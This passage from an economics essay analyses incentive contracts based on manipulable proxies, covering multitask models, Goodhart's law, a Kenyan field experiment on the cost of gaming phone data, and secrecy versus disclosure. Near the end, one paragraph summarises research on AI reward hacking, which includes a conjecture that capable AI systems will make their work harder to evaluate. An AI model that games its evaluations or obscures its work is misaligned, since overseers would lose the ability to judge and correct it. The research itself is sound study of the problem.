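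A proxy can also show whether each person should raise or lower a cause. In another of their examples, if raising the cause helps three quarters of people by 1 and harms the rest by 1, rewarding everyone for raising it achieves an average improvement of 0.5. The sign of the proxy shows which group a person is in, so the institution can reward the first group for raising the cause and the second for lowering it, which increases the average improvement to 1. This works because nobody can manipulate the proxy enough to change its sign.

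These results assume that the variables in the graph have no hidden common causes. In their closing discussion, Yan and colleagues consider an institution that cannot observe some causes of the outcome. Rewarding a proxy that is hard to manipulate might lead people to work on these hidden causes too, and so achieve more than rewarding the visible ones. Citing Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper, they also suggest that such a proxy could help a principal who wants a sparse contract, because rewarding it "can potentially induce interventions on a large number of causal parents" (direct causes).

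This is a remark, not a theorem, and the chain in their proof has only one cause. But we can use the linear model of pay to make the missing argument if we treat manipulation as one more task.

### Deriving the many-causes result

Suppose the outcome has *n* causes. A unit of effort on cause *i* raises the outcome by *B*ᵢ, and effort *a*ᵢ costs the agent *c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ²/2. Manipulation costs *c*ₘ*m*²/2. The principal pays on a single proxy,

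proxy = *s*(*B*₁*a*₁ + … + *B*ₙ*a*ₙ) + *m* + ε,

where the noise ε has variance σ². At a pay rate *b*, a unit of effort on cause *i* earns *bsB*ᵢ and a unit of manipulation earns *b*. The agent equates these with his marginal costs and chooses

*a*ᵢ = *bsB*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ and *m* = *b*/*c*ₘ.

A principal who could see effort would ask for *B*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ on each cause. Under the contract, each effort equals this ideal multiplied by *bs*, so the mix across causes is ideal at any pay rate. The agent needs to know the causes and their *B*ᵢ, but the principal does not. Whether real agents know them is an empirical question.

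Effort raises the proxy only through the outcome, so the agent's pay is the same however he produces a given outcome. He therefore does best to choose the combination of causes with the lowest effort cost, which also maximizes the joint surplus for that outcome. This argument does not depend on quadratic costs.

To find the surplus, let *S* = *B*₁²/*c*₁ + … + *B*ₙ²/*c*ₙ, which is twice the first-best surplus. Substituting the agent's choices gives

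surplus = *bsS* − *b*²(*s*²*S* + 1/*c*ₘ + *r*σ²)/2.

The three terms in brackets come from the cost of useful effort, the cost of manipulation and the risk premium. The best pay rate is *b* = *sS*/(*s*²*S* + 1/*c*ₘ + *r*σ²), and it leaves

surplus = ½*s*²*S*²/(*s*²*S* + 1/*c*ₘ + *r*σ²).

Manipulation is in effect a task worth nothing to the principal, so it lowers the proxy's congruity, the match between the effort it rewards and the effort she wants:

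congruity = *S*/(*S* + 1/(*s*²*c*ₘ)).

In the chain, *S* and *c*ₘ are both 1, and this formula gives the last column of the table above. As the number of causes increases, *S* grows, but the agent still has only one proxy to manipulate and bears only that proxy's noise. The proxy therefore becomes a better basis for pay.

### Ten causes and one proxy

Suppose there are ten causes, every *B*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ equals 1, and *s* and *c*ₘ also equal 1. Suppose too that the proxy is quite noisy, with *r*σ² = 4. The best pay rate is then 0.67, and the agent puts 0.67 units of effort into each cause and 0.67 into manipulation. The outcome is worth 6.67. Subtracting 2.22 for useful effort, 0.22 for manipulation and 0.89 for the risk premium leaves a surplus of 3.33, compared with a first-best surplus of 5.

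Suppose we instead pay on ten separate measures, one for each cause. Each is much more accurate than the proxy, with *r*σ² = 1, and nobody can manipulate it. As with the ten independent tasks earlier, the best rate on each is 0.5 and the total surplus is 2.5. The separate measures would match the proxy's surplus only if *r*σ² fell to 0.5 for each.

With fewer causes, the proxy loses its advantage:

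| Number of causes | First-best surplus | Surplus from separate measures | Surplus from one proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.00 | 8.00 |

Paying on separate measures always achieves half of the first-best surplus here, because each new cause brings a new measure with its own noise. Paying on the single proxy achieves a share that rises from a sixth to four fifths as causes are added.

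The comparison favours the separate measures because it assumes that the agent cannot manipulate them. If he could manipulate each one as easily as the proxy, they would yield only 1.67 with ten causes.

It also assumes that the principal knows what each cause is worth. Suppose only five of the ten matter, each with a *B*ᵢ of √2. *S* is still 10, so the proxy's pay rate and its yield of 3.33 do not change. The separate measures yield 2.5 if the principal knows which five matter, but only 1.25 if she does not know and pays the same rate on all ten, because the agent then spends half his effort on causes that have no effect.

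The difference is larger when some causes are hidden, which is the case Yan and colleagues had in mind. If the principal could measure only four of the original ten causes, she could get at most 2 by paying on them, even with no noise. She would need perfect measures of seven causes to do better than the proxy.

### When the advantage shrinks

Holmström's informativeness principle implies that the principal should still use the separate measures if they are free. In the example with ten equal causes, if the noise is independent, the best combination pays 0.50 on the proxy and 0.25 on each separate measure, for a surplus of 3.75. Adding all ten measures to the proxy raises the surplus by 0.42, so they are worth adding only if they cost less than about 0.04 each.

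Paying on the proxy avoids the errors in measuring each cause, but the causes themselves may still be subject to luck. For example, a rival's campaign may damage customers' goodwill however hard a salesperson works on it. Such shocks affect the outcome and therefore the proxy, so the proxy becomes noisier as the number of causes grows. If all the noise in the ten separate measures comes from independent shocks of this kind, the same shocks raise the proxy's *r*σ² from 4 to 14, and its surplus falls to 2, less than the 2.5 from the separate measures. If the noise in each measure is half shock and half measurement error, the two contracts produce the same surplus.

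*S* grows with the number of causes only if the causes also don't compete for the same effort. If they do compete, like the ten tasks earlier, *S* stays at 1 however many causes there are. The proxy then yields 0.083, compared with 0.25 from paying on one task and 0.045 from paying on all ten, so a principal who needs work on all ten could still prefer the proxy.

The result is different when each extra unit of effort costs the same. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, give each agent a fixed budget and a constant cost for each unit of change, so each agent changes only the variable with the highest reward per unit of cost. Efthymiou and colleagues also find that agents behave very differently under linear costs than under costs that curve upward.

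With linear costs, one proxy would therefore direct effort to only one cause, though that would at least be the cause that raises the outcome most per unit of the budget. But a small change in the cost of manipulation could shift all the agent's effort to manipulation. If a unit of the budget raises the proxy by 3 through the best cause and by 2 through manipulation, the agent spends the whole budget on the cause, but he switches entirely to manipulation if the 2 rises to 4.

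The ideal mix also requires that the causes affect the proxy only through the outcome. In the admissions example, mathematics courses improve research ability, but they also directly help applicants do well on standardized tests. Rewarding test scores therefore encourages too much mathematics compared with other ways to become a better researcher. Suppose one of the ten causes raises the proxy by 5 extra units through a path that bypasses the outcome. The agent then puts six times as much effort into it as into any other cause, and congruity falls from 0.91 to 0.49.

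Finally, a principal may care how the agent achieves the outcome. Efthymiou and colleagues describe a doctor who would rather a patient improve their diet than take cholesterol-lowering drugs, although both reduce the risk of heart disease. A reward for lower risk leaves this choice to the patient, who may prefer the drugs. The formula for the surplus omits the principal's preference between methods.

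### Proxies that share a cause with the outcome

Many variables predict an outcome only because something else affects both. In an example from lending, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, suppose that income affects whether a borrower repays, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on the borrower's socioeconomic background. Under these assumptions, an applicant who gets another qualification to satisfy the bank is no more likely to repay.

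Góis and colleagues show that a bank can often do better by basing its decisions only on causes. But their graph contains only causes and spurious variables of this kind, so the result does not apply to proxies downstream of the outcome.

The linear model shows how much is at stake. Suppose the proxy depends on the first of the ten causes but not on the outcome:

proxy = *a*₁ + *m* + ε.

The agent now puts effort into the first cause and manipulation, and none into the other nine causes. With the same costs and noise as before, congruity is 0.05. The surplus is 0.083, compared with 3.33 for the downstream proxy. If the shared cause is something the agent cannot change, such as family background, he can only manipulate, and the contract is worthless.

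Such a proxy, like accounting earnings, can predict the outcome well and still be a poor basis for pay. If the first cause has a variance of 91 across people and each of the other nine has a variance of 1, a perfect measure of the first cause has a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome.

Bechavod and colleagues imagine what might happen when a university rewards a proxy of this kind. The university discovers that the make of car parents drive to visiting day predicts students' success. If it gives the car a large weight in admissions, families start renting expensive cars. The car then predicts success less well, and the university reduces the weight it gives the car when it next updates the formula.

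Even a correct label for each variable does not settle which ones to reward. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, illustrate this with a car insurer that cannot observe how defensively its customers drive. In their invented numbers:

- Minivan owners drive defensively because many of them are parents, but buying a minivan to get a discount makes nobody safer.
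- Owning a car does not reduce accidents in itself. But people who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, which improves safety by 2 units.
- Learning to ride a motorcycle improves safety by 1 unit because it teaches people how motorcyclists behave. It also makes them more reckless, which reduces safety by 2.

The insurer should therefore reward car ownership and not the motorcycle licence, even though only the licence is a cause of safety. The effect of a reward depends on the actions people take to earn it.

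### Finding out whether a proxy works

Miller and colleagues proved that finding a score that leads to improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. A method that could always find such a score, or correctly report that none exists, could also be used to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. For each pair of linked variables, the user would treat the second as the outcome and assume that people can change only the first. If the method finds a score, the arrow runs from the first variable to the second, and otherwise it runs the other way. Records of past behaviour are not generally enough to determine these directions, so they are not generally enough to design good incentives either.

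A principal who pays on a downstream proxy does not need to know the causes, but she needs some reason to believe that the proxy responds to the outcome and that working on the causes does not take the agent much more effort than manipulating the proxy.

The principal can find the best score by experiment. Shavit and colleagues point out that she is not limited to past records, because she can publish a score and observe how people respond. In their method, she first observes the average outcome with no reward, then rewards one visible variable at a time. The best score weights each variable in proportion to the improvement that rewarding it produced. She does not need to know what actions people can take or how many causes are hidden.

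For a single proxy, this reduces to one comparison between people who are paid on it and people who are not. Suppose that, in the example with ten causes, a trial pay rate of 0.1 raises the average outcome by 1.0 and the average proxy by 1.1. Dividing by the trial rate gives responses of 10 and 11. The formula for the best pay rate then becomes

*b* = response of the outcome/(response of the proxy + *r*σ²) = 10/(11 + 4) = 0.67.

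The principal has found the best rate without learning about the individual causes. The same trial with the proxy that only shares a cause with the outcome would raise the outcome by just 0.1 and the proxy by 0.2.

The experiment requires her to observe the outcome eventually, at least for a sample of people. Shavit and colleagues recommend their approach mainly where the outcome follows soon after the decision, as with short-term creditworthiness. It is less practical for outcomes such as long-term professional success.

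*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to credit datasets. It studies lenders that advise people how to raise their scores. As in the derivation above, each action people take is proportional to its total effect on the score and inversely related to its cost. Scores that took account of the causal links gave people less reason to manipulate variables that do not affect repayment. But the researchers calculated the responses from their model and did not observe borrowers, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about how people behave.

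### When work on the cause does not move the proxy

Miller and colleagues analysed the same chain of cause, outcome and proxy three years before Yan and colleagues and reached a less encouraging result. In their model, rewarding the proxy alone leads to improvement only if working on the cause makes the proxy easier to manipulate. If neither activity makes the other easier or harder, the agent only manipulates the proxy.

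The results differ because work on the cause automatically raises the proxy in Yan and colleagues' model but not in Miller and colleagues' model, where the agent chooses the final value of each variable separately. In the latter model, work on the cause therefore earns the agent nothing in itself.

One formula covers both cases. Let the cost of effort and manipulation be (*a*² + 2*kam* + *m*²)/2, where *k* is positive if they are substitutes and negative if they are complements. An agent who is paid *b* on the proxy then chooses

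*a* = *b*(*s* − *k*)/(1 − *k*²).

If *k* = 0, then *a* = *bs*, as in the chain with independent costs. If *s* = 0, effort on the cause is positive only if *k* is negative, which is Miller and colleagues' result.

Either model can be realistic, depending on the proxy. A professor who writes a recommendation letter has seen the applicant's research, so better research leads to a better letter even if the applicant does nothing more. A CV, by contrast, contains only what the applicant chooses to put in it, and they can add a false claim as easily as a true one.

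A weakness of the example with ten causes is that it assumed manipulation takes no time from real work. If it does, *k* is positive. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the agent puts a third less effort into the cause than with *k* = 0 at the same pay rate. With *s* and *k* both 0.5, he puts in none, although the proxy still responds to the outcome.

### Two proxies can be better than one

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses a classroom example that supports paying on more than one proxy. A student has a fixed amount of effort. Each unit spent studying adds 2 points each to the test score and the homework score. Each unit spent cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points, but only to the score for that task.

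If the teacher grades only the test, the student cheats, because a unit of effort raises the test score by 3 when spent on cheating and by only 2 when spent on studying. If the teacher grades only the homework, the student copies for the same reason. But studying raises both scores, and matching one unit of it would take two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in total. With suitable weights on the test and the homework, the student therefore does best to spend all their effort on studying.

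Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result applies the same test to any number of actions and measures. If the agent can replace the effort the principal wants with a smaller amount of other effort, without lowering any measure, then no scoring rule that rewards higher measures can produce the effort she wants. Otherwise, a linear rule can produce it. They note that their model has no risk aversion, so linear rules succeed for a different reason than in Holmström and Milgrom's work. The principal must also know how each kind of effort affects each measure, which was not necessary with the single downstream proxy.

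The same idea can improve the contract with ten causes. Suppose the principal finds a second proxy with the same sensitivity to the outcome and equal but independent noise, and the agent has to manipulate each one separately. If she splits the pay rate equally between them, real work raises both proxies, while each kind of manipulation raises only one and earns half as much as before. The result is the same as doubling *c*ₘ and halving σ² for a single proxy, and the surplus rises from 3.33 to 4.00. If the same manipulation raises both proxies, the second one reduces only the noise, and the surplus rises only to 3.85.

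## What makes a proxy expensive to manipulate?

Recommendation letters and test scores both help predict which applicants will become good researchers, but applicants can improve them in different ways. The easiest way to get a better letter may be to do better research. Applicants can raise their score on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, by practising GRE questions, but Yan and colleagues point out that this may improve nothing except the score. They conclude that rewarding a proxy is useful when the most efficient way to raise it is to work on something that helps cause the outcome.

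What matters is therefore how expensive manipulation is compared with raising the proxy through the outcome. In the linear model with many causes, congruity captures this, because it equals the share of the rise in the proxy that comes from real work:

*s*²*S*/(*s*²*S* + 1/*c*ₘ),

where, as before, *s* is the proxy's sensitivity to the outcome, *S* is twice the first-best surplus and *c*ₘ sets how fast the cost of manipulation climbs.

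Suppose that *s* and *S* are both 1 for the letter and the test. The test is 90 times easier to manipulate, while the letter is ten times as noisy because professors differ in how generously they write:

| | Letter | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of manipulation, 1/*c*ₘ | 0.1 | 9 |
| Noise, *r*σ² | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the rise that comes from real work | 91% | 10% |
| Best pay rate | 0.48 | 0.10 |
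| Joint surplus | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The letter produces nearly five times the surplus despite its noise.

### Why manipulation works like noise

The best pay rate and the surplus depend on 1/*c*ₘ and *r*σ² only through their sum. A noise-free proxy with 1/*c*ₘ = 4 yields the same surplus as one with *r*σ² = 4 that nobody can manipulate. This is because the principal has to compensate the agent for both manipulation and noise. At a pay rate of *b*, manipulation costs him *b*²/(2*c*ₘ) and noise costs him a risk premium of *b*²*r*σ²/2.

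Holmström and Milgrom noticed this in a footnote to their 1991 paper. If manipulation wastes resources, they wrote, the principal has to weigh the waste against the incentive for real work, and for some cost of manipulation the best incentives are exactly the same as with noise. They did not say what that cost is, but the one-task model gives it. If the measure has no noise but the agent can manipulate it, the best pay rate is

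*b* = 1/(1 + *c*/*c*ₘ),

which equals the original 1/(1 + *rc*σ²) when *c*ₘ = 1/(*r*σ²). Weak incentives can therefore make sense even for a large firm that is indifferent to risk.

Some manipulation does more damage than wasting the agent's time. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her performance rating. Cheating this way took little effort, but a school that uses the scores to find students who need help would then miss some of them.

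Suppose each unit of manipulation harms the principal by *h*. The total harm, *hb*/*c*ₘ, grows in proportion to the pay rate, and the best rate becomes

*b* = (*sS* − *h*/*c*ₘ)/(*s*²*S* + 1/*c*ₘ + *r*σ²).

If *h*/*c*ₘ is at least as large as *sS*, the principal should not pay on the proxy at all. Noise alone never justifies this in the one-task model, where a small incentive is always worth having.

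### Assessors, instruments and penalties

A principal can make a proxy harder to manipulate by having someone other than the agent produce it. A professor who exaggerates in every recommendation letter will lose credibility with admissions committees, so an applicant cannot easily talk the professor into exaggerating. This protection weakens if the assessor shares the agent's interests. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research by Camacho and Conover on a Colombian welfare programme, where manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility formula. Adding more measures does not necessarily help. The same paper cites a finding by Niehaus and others that extra poverty indicators can make a programme worse at reaching the poor when officials are corrupt,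 because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

Physical measurement also protects a proxy, because it is easier to lie about a possession than to get rid of it. After a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, 16% fewer people admitted to owning one in a follow-up survey. An inspector who looked for the television would make lying harder, but people could still hide it. Camacho and Conover report anecdotes of Colombian families who hid their assets and even borrowed children. Measuring with instruments can also fail to prevent manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues list pollution monitoring in China among the documented cases.

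In the model, penalties can stop manipulation. If each unit of manipulation carries an expected fine of *f*, the agent does not manipulate unless the pay rate exceeds *f*. In the example with ten causes, a principal who no longer had to worry about manipulation would raise the pay rate from 0.67 to 0.71. If she catches one unit of manipulation in ten, the fine for each unit caught has to be at least 7.1 to deter manipulation at a pay rate of 0.71. If agents learn to halve their chance of being caught, the same fine deters manipulation only up to a pay rate of 0.36.

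Enforcement can teach people how to evade it. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how inspectors worked and get around the ban more effectively, according to a study by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

### Giving less weight to data that people can alter

If everyone manipulates a proxy by the same amount, the principal can subtract that amount and still see who did best. The manipulation wastes effort, but she loses no information. If some people manipulate more than others, she learns less from a high score, because it may come from a good candidate or a skilled manipulator.

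Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to such data. Their examples include banks that use credit scores and search engines that rank websites. In their model, each person has a natural level η, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. If she gives the data a weight β, she sees

data = η + βγ,

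because people manipulate more when the data count for more. She wants a decision as close to η as possible, and her decision is β times the data plus a constant.

Suppose η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The constant removes any average error, so the mean squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people. The second comes from differences in gaming ability, which affect the decision by β² because β determines both how much people manipulate and how much the manipulated data count. Four possible weights give these results:

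| Weight on the data | Mean squared error | Weight that best fits the resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

A naive decision-maker studies data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate, finds that a weight of 1 fits perfectly, and adopts it. Once people respond to that weight, her decisions are no better than if she had ignored the data. If she keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond, she may settle at 0.68, where the weight she uses is also the one that best fits the data people produce in response. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. They prove that she can do better by committing to a lower weight, here 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from the fixed point barely reduces accuracy on the existing data, but it noticeably reduces manipulation and so improves the data.

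Keeping to the lower weight is hard, because once people have responded to 0.59, the decision maker will see reason in the data to raise it to 0.74. Competition makes this harder still, because a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that a government might improve decisions by intervening in such a market.

In this model, the decision-maker cares only about accuracy, not about the effort people waste, and nothing people do in response to her rule makes them better candidates. A principal who wants to encourage real work through a downstream proxy may prefer to give it more weight than is optimal here. In both models, though, the weight should be lower when the proxy is easier to manipulate.

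Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends the approach to several kinds of data, where people differ in how well they can game each kind. As Frankel and Kartik describe it, Ball mainly asks how an intermediary should combine the data into one score when it shares the decision-maker's aims but cannot control her decisions. A credit bureau that gives lenders only a score is roughly in this position. Reducing every weight by the same proportion would achieve nothing, because a lender could scale the score back up. But the intermediary can change the relative weights, and a lender who sees only the score can't undo that. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker who can commit should respond less to every kind of data than she would at the fixed point.

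### Measuring the cost in Kenya

To use these models, a principal must know how easily people can alter each kind of data. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much like those many Kenyan lenders use to decide on small loans. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan.

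In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the researchers randomly assigned them a reward for one particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The size of the response showed how costly each behaviour was to change. The model assumes that this cost grows with the square of the change, so the estimates imply the following costs for ten more than usual in a week:

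| Behaviour | Estimated cost of ten more |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 56 cents |
| Different people who send a text | $3.02 |

Incoming calls, which somebody else has to make, are more than twice as expensive to manipulate as outgoing calls. For texts there is almost no difference, perhaps because a friend can send ten in a minute.

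In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report estimated manipulation costs for more than 60 behaviours. The highest is for the share of time people spent within 500 metres of the research office, and it is so high that participants can hardly have responded to the reward. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

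The researchers then built rules to guess participants' characteristics, such as income and intelligence, from their phone use. They compared a standard statistical method with one that anticipated how people would respond to the rule. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text. The rule that anticipated responses reduced the weight on calls by only 13% but the weight on texts by 73%. Based on the estimated costs, a participant who knew the standard rule had a reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week.

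In the last stage, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers told some of them only this. They showed others the exact formula and gave them a calculator for working out their earnings. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics:

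| | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the adjusted rule and disclosing that instead increased the error by only 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant for all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

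The experiment is good evidence that a principal can measure manipulation costs in advance and use them. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit elsewhere. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, and participants had a week to respond, with a few dollars at stake. With more practice or higher stakes, they could have found easier ways to manipulate the proxy. The experiment also did not test whether a proxy can encourage real work, because making more calls for a week does not make someone a high earner.

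Cheaper approaches had mixed results. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff at the Nairobi centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on these guesses still did much better than the standard method for one characteristic and about the same for another. Excluding the most easily manipulated behaviours sometimes made predictions worse, because even these carried useful information.

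### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. Frankel and Kartik quote the original wording. People usually quote *Goodhart's law* in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the linear model, the law follows because past records don't show how easy a proxy is to manipulate. Nobody manipulates a proxy before anyone is paid on it, so two proxies with the same sensitivity and noise have the same correlation with the outcome, even if one is a hundred times easier to manipulate. In the Kenyan data too, behaviours that predicted income or intelligence equally well differed greatly in how hard they were to manipulate, and one of the best predictors, the phone's average battery level, was easy to change.

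The model does not imply that every measure fails as a target. With ten causes and *c*ₘ = 1, 91% of the rise in the proxy comes from real work, so the proxy remains a good guide to the outcome. But *c*ₘ may not stay at 1. Once one person has worked out how to manipulate a measure, others can copy the method, and in 2020 Björkegren and colleagues found the phrase "hack your credit score" on more than 50,000 websites. If manipulation becomes cheaper while real work remains as hard as before, the example changes as follows:

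| *c*ₘ | Share of the rise from real work | Best pay rate | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus if the rate stays at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.42 | 2.08 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.44 | −18.67 |

A principal who notices that the correlation has changed can limit the damage by cutting the pay rate, but one who relies on the old correlation can end up much worse off than if she had never used the proxy.

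The proxy gets worse only if the agent's ability to manipulate grows faster than his ability to do the work. If he becomes twice as good at both, so that all his costs halve, real work still accounts for 91% of the rise, and the surplus more than doubles, to 7.69.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They assume that the quality of the system's work has many dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has limited resources and responds to the evaluation. They prove that such a system will put too little effort into the dimensions left out. If combining tools creates new dimensions of quality, the share that the evaluation covers falls toward zero as the system gets more tools, unless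 spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang doubt that a single overall score could help, because it gives feedback in only one direction. But their proof attaches each reward to a separate dimension, which excludes a single proxy that all the dimensions affect. A score proportional to overall quality would direct effort correctly even though it is a single number. Whether an AI system could manipulate such a score with little effort is a separate question. Wang and Huang conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently capable systems will put resources into making their work harder to evaluate, and they leave experimental tests of their predictions to future work.

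### Secrecy or disclosure

Keeping a proxy secret makes it harder to manipulate, because agents first have to find out what it is. In a study in Kenya, when participants did not know the formula, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did know it.

Keeping a downstream proxy secret need not discourage real work. A university can announce that it rewards research ability without revealing its measure, and applicants can still improve their chances by becoming better researchers. Secrecy would not work as well if the university rewarded particular causes of research ability, such as certain courses, because applicants would have to guess which ones to take. Agents also need to trust that the hidden measure depends on the outcome. Alternatively, a principal can publish a list of possible measures and draw one at random,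 which keeps agents uncertain without hiding the rules.

But secrecy helps most with the proxies that cause the largest losses if the secret gets out. Suppose secrecy prevents all manipulation of the letter and the test in the earlier example, and the principal sets her pay rates accordingly. The surplus from the letter rises only from 0.24 to 0.25, while the surplus from the test rises from 0.05 to 0.45. If applicants then learn how the principal uses each proxy, the surplus from the letter falls back to 0.24, but the surplus from the test falls to −3.26.

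People can work out a secret decision rule. Björkegren and colleagues retell a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying an African lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Podimata notes that people adapt strategically even though they seldom have full information about the rules. A principal who updates a secret rule whenever it stops working may find out too late, because feedback can take years. Updating may also fail to improve the rule. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the updated rules kept alternating between two bad versions. Full secrecy may also be illegal, since the European Union's data protection regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

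A principal may also prefer secrecy for reasons other than preventing gaming. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies and public bodies that make decisions about people are themselves, to varying degrees, agents of the public, and can use the fear of gaming as an excuse to hide biased or careless work. Their example is an algorithm Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women.

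Cofone and Strandburg accept that gaming can waste effort and make decisions less accurate. But they point out that disclosure can be partial. An organisation can publish how often its decisions are wrong, in which direction and for which groups, without helping anyone to game them. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, Cofone and Strandburg would require the organisation to justify its design or disclose more.

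Disclosure can make decisions more accurate even when gaming takes little effort, according to a study by Wang and others that Cofone and Strandburg cite. Björkegren and colleagues explain one way this could happen. If the people who can manipulate a measure most easily are also the ones the principal wants to select, their manipulation helps her identify them.

These arguments favour choosing a proxy and a pay rate that would still work if everyone knew about them, and treating secrecy as an extra protection. Going further and disclosing everything can reduce accuracy. In the Kenyan experiment, the adjusted rule's error was 11% higher when the rule was disclosed than when it was secret. A principal can estimate the loss from disclosure before revealing anything. Björkegren and colleagues used a model and measured manipulation costs to predict a 9.8% loss from replacing a secret standard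 rule with a disclosed adjusted one, close to the 9.3% they observed.

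## What if the proxy is expensive to measure?

The principal pays to measure a proxy, while the agent bears the burden of manipulating it, and a proxy can be expensive to measure but easy to manipulate, or the reverse. A blood test for anaemia, on which some health programmes base pay, is expensive to carry out and hard to fake. A surprise inspection of a restaurant kitchen takes up an inspector's morning, but the staff may need only a few minutes to hide the worst of the mess. Text messages take little money to count and little effort to inflate. A proxy is more useful if it is hard to manipulate, but expensive measurement only uses up money.

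If the principal always measures, a cost *F* per measurement doesn't change the best pay rate. It affects only whether the incentive is worth having, so costly measures are a reason for sparse contracts. But the principal can also choose to measure only some of the time.

### Measuring rarely and paying more

Suppose the principal measures the proxy with probability *q*, and makes the random draw after the agent has done the work. If she measures, the agent gets his fixed pay plus *b*/*q* times the proxy's deviation from its expected level. Otherwise, he gets only the fixed pay. Raising the proxy by one unit earns him *b*/*q* with probability *q*, so the expected pay rate is still *b*. The variance of his pay is *q* × (*b*/*q*)²σ², or *b*²σ²/*q*.

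The principal has to pay on the proxy's deviation from its expected level, because otherwise randomly choosing whether to measure would add risk to the agent's pay. With *b* = 1, *q* = 0.5, σ² = 4 and an expected level of 10, the variance of that pay is 8. If she paid 2 per unit of the whole proxy, the agent would expect 20 when she measured and nothing when she didn't, which would add 100 to the variance.

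A mean–variance approximation sets the risk premium at *r*/2 times the variance, whatever the distribution of pay. The total cost of the incentive is then

*rb*²σ²/(2*q*) + *qF*.

Setting the slope with respect to *q* to zero gives

*q* = *b*σ√(*r*/(2*F*)),

capped at 1. With *r* = *b* = 1, σ² = 4 and *F* = 8, the best probability is 0.5:

| Probability of measuring | Pay rate when measured | Risk premium | Expected measurement cost | Total cost |
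|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8 |

Measuring at random can make incentives worthwhile when measuring every time would cost too much. In the one-task model with *r* = *c* = σ² = 1, the surplus before measurement costs is 0.25, so a principal who always measured at a cost of 0.30 would lose 0.05. If she measures 29% of the time and sets an expected pay rate of 0.23, the surplus after measurement costs is 0.025. The pay rate is lower than the usual 0.50 because a higher rate would now require either more measurement or more risk. If measurement costs 0.50 or more, no incentive is worthwhile.

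In this approximation, measuring with probability one half is like taking half a measurement. Measuring with probability *q* costs *qF* on average and raises the variance to σ²/*q*, while taking *n* independent measurements costs *nF* and lowers it to σ²/*n*. If *F* were only 0.5 in the example with σ² = 4, the formula without its cap would give 2. The principal should then measure twice, if the noise comes from measurement error and not from luck in the outcome.

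### What limits the size of payments

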